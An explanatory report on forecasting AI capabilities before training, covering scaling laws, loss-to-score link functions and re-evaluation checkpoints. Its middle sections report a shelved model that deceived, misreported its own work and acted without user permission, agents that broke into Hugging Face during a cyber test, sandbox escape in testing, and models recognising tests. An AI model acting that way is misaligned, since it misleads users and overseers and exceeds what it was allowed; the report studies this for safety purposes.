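# Forecasting AI capabilities before training, and re-evaluating models at multiples of effective compute

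## What is known before a training run and what only after it

Capability forecasting is the practice of predicting, before a developer trains an AI model, what the finished model will be able to do. A company about to train a large language model (a program that produces text and computer code by predicting one small piece at a time) knows how many chips it will run, for how long, on what data, and roughly what the training will cost. But it has to test the trained model to find out whether it can, for example, break into a well-defended computer network. Developers have tried to address this by forecasting from smaller models, and by repeating the tests each time effective compute, a measure of the training behind a model, grows by a fixed factor, so that a dangerous ability cannot go unnoticed for long.

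### Before the run

A language model consists of an architecture, which is its design, and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the output is good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends it as a first filter for regulators, partly because anyone with the plan of a run can estimate it before the model exists. The paper rules out capability tests as a first filter because they come too late.

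The estimate is simple multiplication. Their example is one NVIDIA A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the chip can do at most 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in that time. Real chips spend part of the week waiting for data from other chips, which is why engineers also multiply by utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

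Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 A100s for 90 days and expects a utilisation of 40%. The run would use 10,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just short of the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers, but the developer can measure it in a short trial on the same machines. If it were 35% or 45%, the total would change by an eighth. Heim and Koessler are not concerned about errors of that size, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year.

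They are also frank that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, and cruder still for the risk.

### Pre-training

The first and longest stage is pre-training. The model receives a very large amount of text and, at each position, predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The loss is the model's average prediction error on held-out text, which the developer kept out of training, so a lower loss is better. Engineers track the loss during training, and they have a fair idea beforehand of its final value because, across many models, it has followed a smooth curve in compute, model size and data. The formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law.

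People care about a model's performance on tasks more than its loss. Developers measure this performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an early and still useful paper from the AI developer Anthropic, argued that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can predict.

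Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher behaved similarly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%. All versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion version scored 60%. In a series of Google models that write short programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem changed very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% as the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

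Ganguli and colleagues explain that a model's loss can be predictable even when its performance on a particular task is not, because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. They compare this to weather, where a season's average is much easier to forecast than a single day. Very little of the world's text consists of three-digit sums, so a model could go from hopeless to competent at them with hardly any change in its average error over all text.

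The three graphs were picked for their abruptness, and the team interpreted them after the results were known. They did not test a forecast by giving someone only the small models and comparing the prediction with the large model's score. The graphs therefore show that scores jumped, but not that no method could have predicted it. Still, anyone who had only the GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters would have had only near-zero scores to forecast from.

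During pre-training, a developer can pause to test a saved copy of the partly trained model. This somewhat reduces the uncertainty about the final model's capabilities but doesn't remove it, because the saved copy is still quite different from the model people will use.

### Post-training and evaluation

Post-training is all the training after the initial training on text. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Compute is a worse guide to capabilities at this stage. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest they knew of. Yet enhancements after pre-training can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training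 compute would. Heim and Koessler also note that the scaling laws of the time described only pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning has since come to use a larger share of compute, so this limitation matters more now.

Developers then run safety evaluations and compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold for cybersecurity called Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra explains that a model that reaches this threshold can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

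A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers haven't found the way to bring it out. Elicitation is the attempt to rule out the second possibility with better prompts, tools and extra fine-tuning. Ganguli and colleagues had already noted that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody supplies the right input. They gave the example of AI Dungeon, a game built on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities. An evaluation therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Even that lower bound has become harder to trust. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 model showed more signs of recognising tests as tests than the previous version did.

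Release is the last stage, and the discovery continues there, now with the public doing the experiments.

### A late discovery: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it on 28 September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, says the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools where this could be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

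By then the training was over. According to the Journal's full article, reprinted in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the launch was days or weeks away. OpenAI had separately paused the training of some other models the week before, and told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of them. The company presumably would not have set a tentative October date if it had expected the test results. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the second. Making it more persistent seems to have made it worse at staying within its instructions, though Jain did not say so that directly.

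The tests in this case revealed bad conduct, which is different from ability. Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not have helped predict that the model would misreport its own work.

GPT-6 Astra is a closer example of a developer learning late what its model could do. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026), OpenAI paused activities involving the model on 7 August because internal evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Its earlier models had been rated one level lower, at High. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in further testing by experts, the model discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser, chained them together, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI announced the Critical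 rating on 1 September, so even with the model available to test, it took 25 days to confirm the suspicion it had first voiced in August.

### Why lateness matters

Testing for dangerous abilities just before release can come too late, because a model can do harm before then. Its weights exist as files on the developer's machines from the first day of training, and anyone who copies them has the model without the monitoring that surrounds it. If the weights are stolen before the model is evaluated, the thief may have a model whose abilities nobody has measured. AI agents could also steal weights. In its analysis of threats from GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI warns that agents doing research may have "opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights". The passage does not report an actual theft.

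Internal use of AI models has already caused harm. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has a separate section on this. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. The harm therefore came from an evaluation meant to find out what the models could do. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has never publicly named and has since deactivated. According to the Journal's article in Mint, many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release, so a rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered them.

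Safeguards also take time to build. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to Seetharaman (2026). OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to establish stronger safeguards, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came nearly two months later. Some of that time surely went into improving the product, so two months is a loose upper estimate for the safety work. Still, a developer that learns of a new danger a week before launch must either delay or launch without protection. If it had learned of the danger before training, it could have built the defences during training.

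### Forecasts and checkpoints

A capability forecast is meant to provide that head start by predicting, before a training run, how the finished model will score on stated tasks. If the forecast is accurate, the developer knows which safeguards to have ready and might even decide against the run.

The second remedy requires less foresight. The developer must repeat its evaluations at set points, called checkpoints. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of the weights.) The trigger is either elapsed time or growth in effective compute, which is roughly training compute adjusted for better methods. The checkpoint interval is the factor by which effective compute may grow between two rounds of tests. Developers have written such intervals into their safety policies since 2023.

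Testing at checkpoints still depends on forecasts. Suppose a developer had tested the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the sums discussed earlier, seen a score of 8%, and decided it could let compute grow fourfold before testing again. The GPT-3 models all trained on about the same amount of text, so four times the compute means about 52 billion parameters. A straight line through that score and the 1% scored at 6 billion parameters, on a logarithmic scale of size, gives about 21% at 52 billion. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two scores, a standard choice for percentages because it stays between 0 and 100, gives about 81%. Extended to 175 billion parameters, the line gives 32% and the curve 99%, while the real model scored 80%.

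Two data points are too few for a serious forecast, but the problem they show is general. If the level of real concern were 50%, the fourfold interval would be safe on the first reading and dangerously long on the second. Deciding between the two readings requires a claim about how fast the score can climb, and that claim is a forecast, even if the developer never writes it down.

Forecasts also depend on repeated testing. Each round of tests supplies new scores to fit and exposes errors in the last prediction. Frequent testing also makes forecasting easier, because each forecast has to cover, say, a fourfold increase in effective compute rather than a hundredfold one. It can also catch changes that a compute-based forecast would miss. An update that comes mostly from post-training may add little to the compute count but still change a model's behaviour a good deal, which is a reason to schedule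 tests by elapsed time as well as by compute.

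## Forecasting the loss of a model from smaller runs

Of all the things a developer might want to predict about a model, the loss has the best record. The usual formula has three constants:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and C is the training compute in FLOP. A model with a loss of 2 nats typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%. The term a·C^(−b) is the part of the loss that extra compute can remove, where a sets its size and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks.

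E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, interpret it as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability of the text itself. After the words "my sister lives in", many continuations are reasonable, and even a perfect model could only give each the right probability. E differs between kinds of text, so a loss forecast is always for a particular test text.

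### From small runs to a large one

Developers first choose a recipe: an architecture, a data mix, a rule for how model size and the amount of text grow with compute, and rules for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They train several small models by that recipe, fit the formula to the losses, and use it to predict the loss at the compute of the planned run. Then they train the large model and compare its loss with the prediction.

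Suppose, with invented numbers, that three small runs give these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.70 |
| 10^20 | 2.40 |
| 10^21 | 2.19 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.30 and the next by 0.21, which is 0.7 times as much. Under the formula, this ratio stays the same for every further tenfold increase. The next three drops are therefore 0.147, 0.103 and 0.072, and the forecast loss for a run of 10^24 FLOP is 1.87. If the drops continued forever, those after the first two would add up to 0.49, which puts E at 1.70. The other constants are b = 0.155 and a = 877.

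Three runs are too few in practice. If the middle model had scored 2.41 instead of 2.40, the same arithmetic would give a forecast of 1.80 and an E of 1.50, so an error of 0.01 in one small run moves the forecast by 0.07. More runs help, but *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that many different sets of constants can fit the same small runs almost equally well. Its method searches these near-equal fits for the most extreme loss that any of them predicts at the target size. Unlike a single number, the resulting range shows how uncertain the forecast is. Prediction intervals, covered in a later section, serve a similar purpose.

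Leaving out E is a worse mistake. Without it, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the line through the last two runs above forecasts a loss of 1.66, which is below the floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found the same error in forecasts for Pythia, a public family of language models. A law without E put the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 nats too low. Including E cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6% for one version of the training data, and from 22% to 10% for a version without duplicates.

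### GPT-4 and Delphi

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula, including the irreducible term, to models that used the same training methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The target was the loss on OpenAI's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to OpenAI, the forecast predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and a graph shows GPT-4 sitting on the fitted curve. (The company also forecast scores on a coding test, which the next section takes up.)

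OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results. It wasn't strictly a forecast before training, though the information it needed was already available before the run. More seriously, nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction, because the report gives no error figure and its graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

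More details are public for a test using Delphi, a set of models from the open research project Marin. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, reports that the team registered its forecast in advance. The largest run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. The forecast, based on runs with about 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the final loss.

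*Meta Models* (2026) later compared several methods on seven large Delphi runs, using 81 smaller ones for fitting. The Delphi team's forecast missed by an average of 0.018 nats, while a plain fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' standard formula missed by 0.149. Both used small runs from the same suite, so the fitting method matters a lot. A new method in *Meta Models*, which uses a second model to predict the standard formula's errors, missed by an average of only 0.009 nats. But that result came after the runs were finished, and the method missed by 0.032 on the largest run.

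### What the forecast takes for granted

The forecast works only if the large model falls on the same curve as the small ones. The data mix and architecture must stay the same, and the settings must be equally well tuned at every size. The larger run also must not enter a different regime, for example by running out of fresh text or becoming unstable.

The best evidence on tuning comes from a disagreement about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so for a fixed budget, a larger model must train on less text. L(C) doesn't include N or D, so using it assumes that the developer already has a good rule for dividing the budget.

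Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that the best model size grows as training compute to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found an exponent of about 0.5, which means that with ten times the compute, model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on over four times as much text and did better on a large range of tasks.

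Why had the earlier extrapolation gone wrong? Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, because the 2020 experiments had used one schedule for all runs instead of fitting it to the length of each. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs. They recreated the 2020 setup on two collections of web text and then corrected it piece by piece. The exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

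| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Recreation of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the compute of the final layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

(The 2020 team's own uncorrected exponent was 0.88. Their 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text in each training step.)

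The main causes were errors that distorted the results for small models most, while the schedule mattered little. Leaving the final layer out of the compute count understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warmup, when the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, was so long that small models reached their compute limit during it or soon after. Every model used the same batch size, which left small models with only a few hundred training steps. Each error changed the slope of the curve, so predictions became less accurate the further the curve was extrapolated.

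A close fit to small runs is weak evidence that a law will hold for a large run. On RefinedWeb, the recreated 2020 law had an R² of 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit), and the corrected law had 0.997, so a forecaster looking at the graph would not have seen that the 2020 law was wrong.

The two groups also disagreed about how fast the loss itself falls. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares an exponent of 0.057 from the 2020 work with 0.155 to 0.178 from the Chinchilla work, and traces much of the disagreement to how each group counted parameters. The 2020 team left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a larger share of a small model. Part of the gap also comes from whether the fit includes the irreducible term, E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found in a survey that nearly all studies without this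 term report an exponent of about 0.05, whereas the part of the loss above E falls with an exponent of about 0.154. The invented runs above show the same effect, since a straight line through the first two has an exponent of 0.051, though the true b is 0.155.

### The replication of the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their rule in three ways. One was to fit a formula with separate terms for size and data, now usually called the Chinchilla law:

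L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate this fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a graph in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Using 240 of the models, they got an E of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a β of 0.37 instead of 0.28. Their constants fitted the recovered data much better.

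They also noticed that the original confidence intervals, which express how precisely the experiments determine a constant, were impossibly narrow. The interval for the exponent of the best model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, while the original team probably had fewer than 500. The interval that Besiroglu and colleagues found was about 50 times wider.

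The original constants were off because the fitting program stopped too early. The program searches for the constants with the smallest error and stops when further changes make little difference. The original team had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look tiny. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The published constants were also rounded too much. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, even though Chinchilla used 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with the other two estimation methods.

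The main conclusion and Chinchilla's success therefore both still stand. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again with a different tool and found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times wider than the published one.

The error does matter for forecasting loss, though. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the original constants (before rounding) predict a loss of 1.92, and the corrected ones predict 1.97. With a thousand times more compute, divided equally between size and data, the predictions are 1.77 and 1.86. The gap nearly doubles, and as compute increases further it keeps growing towards the difference between the two values of E.

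### When the formula itself is wrong

Even a correct fit can extrapolate badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the Chinchilla law matched the recovered runs of one type well when fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs and predicted runs with 50 times more compute, the match was worse, and it deteriorated further as the compute gap grew. Their alternative, which simulates training in a simplified mathematical form and includes the batch size, predicted losses better at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs. Still, the largest of these used about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

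In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) identified one reason for such errors. The Chinchilla law assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size, but in their measurements it lowered the loss more for larger models. They accounted for this by adding one constant, a power k to which they raised the sum of the law's size and data terms. On their own models, this cut the average error for the most distant predictions from 5.2% to 0.7%, but that test had only three runs. On seven runs from another group's data, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

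A developer can avoid some of this trouble by keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fitting loss to compute alone. Videau and colleagues write that frontier developers rely almost exclusively on such fits. The resulting forecast applies only to models trained at that ratio.

### Changing the data or the architecture

Developers usually change the data mix between generations, and several groups have tried to include it in the formula. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes one proposal in which the mix changes only E. If that were right, a developer could keep the old rate of improvement and would only have to find the new floor. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) instead reports good predictions for larger models from laws that take the share of each data source as an input. But its large runs used about as much compute as its small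 ones, so it extrapolated much less far than the GPT-4 forecast did.

Loss is harder to forecast when training text is repeated. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that the usual scaling law underestimated loss at high compute when the data mix included repetition. The paper's replacement law, which accounts for data quality and repetition, was fitted on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and stayed accurate up to 7 billion. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), forecasts were also noticeably worse for mixes of filtered and unfiltered text than for mixes of languages or subjects.

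Forecasters usually start again with new small runs for a new architecture. *ArchSpace* (2026) fits a separate law for each design, freezes the constants, and then trains larger models to check the predictions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also fits each family of models separately.

Sometimes the developer has to change the architecture during a run. Marin built a 32-billion-parameter model largely by scaling up a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. Marin reports that the loss became unstable after about 70,000 training steps. The team fixed this by adding QK-norm, an operation that keeps certain numbers inside the model from growing too large. The smaller model had not needed it, so a forecast based on the original recipe would have predicted the loss of a model that Marin never finished training.

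## From predicted loss to predicted task scores

Forecasters usually predict a model's task score in two steps. They first forecast its loss, then convert that loss into a score with a second fitted curve, called the link function. The second step is needed because nobody can tell from a forecast loss of 1.87 nats alone whether a model will pass a chemistry exam.

The link function is normally S-shaped. A weak model has a high loss and scores no better than guessing, while a strong one has a low loss and scores close to the maximum, so the score must climb somewhere in between. A common formula is

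score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the maximum score and L is the loss. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and m, and k sets how steeply the score climbs as the loss falls.

### From compute to percentage correct

Take again the three invented runs that gave a forecast loss of 1.87 at 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer also gave the small models a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so that g is 25%:

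| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.70 | 26.1% |
| 10^20 | 2.40 | 31.2% |
| 10^21 | 2.19 | 43.2% |
| 10^24 | 1.87 (forecast) | ? |

If m is 100%, the curve through these scores has k = 6 and L₀ = 2.00. For the planned model, k(L − L₀) is 6 × (1.87 − 2.00) = −0.78, and e^(−0.78) is 0.458. The forecast score is therefore 25 + 75/1.458, or about 76%.

Both steps can go wrong. An error of 0.01 in the loss of one small run moved the forecast loss from 1.87 to 1.80, where the same link function gives 83%. The maximum score, m, is also uncertain. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. With m at 90%, a slightly different curve fits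 the same three scores just as well and gives a forecast of 73%. No small model scored above 44%, so the data don't determine which maximum is right.

### The loss on the correct answer

The first step can use the loss over general text, but many forecasters prefer task loss, which is the loss on the test's correct answers. They give the model a question and measure how low a probability it assigns to the correct answer. Unlike the score, task loss can improve while a small model still gets nearly every question wrong.

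A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a better task loss but picks the wrong option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high when the correct answer's probability was divided by the total for all the options. Scoring the answers as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

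A link function can average over such shifts because a benchmark has many questions. Its predictions will be misleading if a large model starts to assign probability to the wrong options in a way that the small models did not.

### GPT-4 on HumanEval

OpenAI skipped the loss in its forecast of GPT-4's coding ability. HumanEval is a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law in compute:

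−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

It fitted α and k to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives a different result from the percentage people normally quote. If a model has pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems, the ordinary average is 50%, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. Difficult problems therefore count for more, and the average can't be calculated if a small model never solves one of the problems, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and made a forecast for each group.

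OpenAI calls its forecast for the third-easiest group, the one it shows in a graph, very accurate. Its forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 scored lower than forecast on the easiest group. As with the loss, OpenAI gives no error figure. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished and used only information available before training started, which makes this a better test than a curve fitted to the results afterwards.

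The 15 excluded problems are the most relevant to safety, because a new ability often means solving problems that no smaller model could solve. GPT-4 could have solved all 15 or none without affecting the accuracy of the forecast.

### Llama 3 on ARC Challenge

Meta used the two-step method to forecast the ARC Challenge score of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, so the target had 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. Meta fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, and then an S-shaped link function from that loss to accuracy. Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, again without giving a number.

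For the second step, Meta fitted the link function to its older Llama 2 models as well as the small runs. The Llama 2 models had a different data mix and tokenizer, and even the smallest had used about eight times the compute of the largest small run. The link function therefore had to be extrapolated much less far than the loss law. The target was also not very demanding, because GPT-4 had scored 96% on ARC Challenge the year before and there was little doubt that Llama 3 would score high too.

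### Model ladders for OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI published a forecast whose errors readers can check task by task. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the task scores of two larger OLMo 2 models. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the team trained each size on four different amounts of text. One target model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens.

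The 16 small models used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total, which is 3.2% of the compute of the 7B model, 1.3% of that of the 13B model, and less than 1% of the two combined. The largest small run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolated to about 80 times that compute for the 7B model and 200 times for the 13B model.

The first step predicted the task loss from model size and data, using the Chinchilla law. The second step used an S-shaped link function, fitted to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy because the team also tested saved copies from partway through each small run. These are the errors for the 7-billion model:

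| Task | Error in the loss | Error in accuracy when given the true loss | Error of the whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

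(The errors are relative to the true value. A forecast of 50% for a model that scores 60% would have an error of 16.7%.)

The average error over the eight tasks was 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion one. The errors of the two steps sometimes cancelled out, as on Social IQa. On ARC Challenge they added up, because the forecast loss was too high and the link function gave too low a score even when given the true loss. Meta reported success on the same benchmark when extrapolating much further, so one good forecast on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

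The team also found a way to tell in advance which forecasts were likely to be unreliable. They measured how much their largest small model's loss on each task fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of its training run. Tasks with larger fluctuations had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82. OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, was one of the noisy tasks. The team had already left BoolQ and Winogrande out of the main eight benchmarks because they were too noisy. On Winogrande, the link function was off by 23.7% even when given the true loss.

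The forecasts were for an unusual test format. The team measured the model's loss on each possible answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice, rather than showing it a list of options marked A to D. They did this because models cannot handle lettered options until they have several billion parameters, more than any model in the ladder had. They acknowledge that lettered questions reflect the abilities of larger models more accurately, but they left that forecast to future work. The team also used the ladder to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model. The ladder used only 0.45% as much compute as that model, and the errors were larger.

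### One step or two

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that predicting loss first is unnecessary, because errors in that step grow when loss is converted into accuracy. They predict accuracy directly from compute with the formula that OpenAI used for pass rates, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The direct predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, errors averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school maths problems).

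Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error was over 30 points. The results probably differ because Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated 6.7-fold rather than 80- or 200-fold, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for this test, and dropped runs that scored less than five points above guessing. They also say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. A direct formula therefore seems a good choice shortly before a large run, when a developer already has fairly capable models, but a poor one for extrapolating from much less compute.

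Either way, the forecast holds only for the data mix of the small runs. When Krajewski and colleagues trained the same kind of models on C4, a collection of web text, general question answering still improved smoothly, but the models did no better than chance on code and maths. (The record over many published experiments is also mixed: Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases.)

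### Forecasts from other people's models

Most public model families come in only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed pooling families from many developers. This is difficult because the same amount of compute produces more capable models in some families than in others.

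Ruan and colleagues started with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so many of the scores overlap. To reduce this overlap, they used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few weighted sums. Three sums captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a measure of something like general ability, captured nearly 80%. The second gave most weight to maths and code, and the third to programming.

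They then related these abilities to compute within each family:

ability = θ·log(C) + ν

The slope θ and the height ν differ between families. For general ability, the straight line fitted well in each family, with an R² above 0.9. Finally, an S-shaped curve turns a weighted combination of the three abilities into a score on another, usually harder task. All families share this curve, so the fit uses data from every model.

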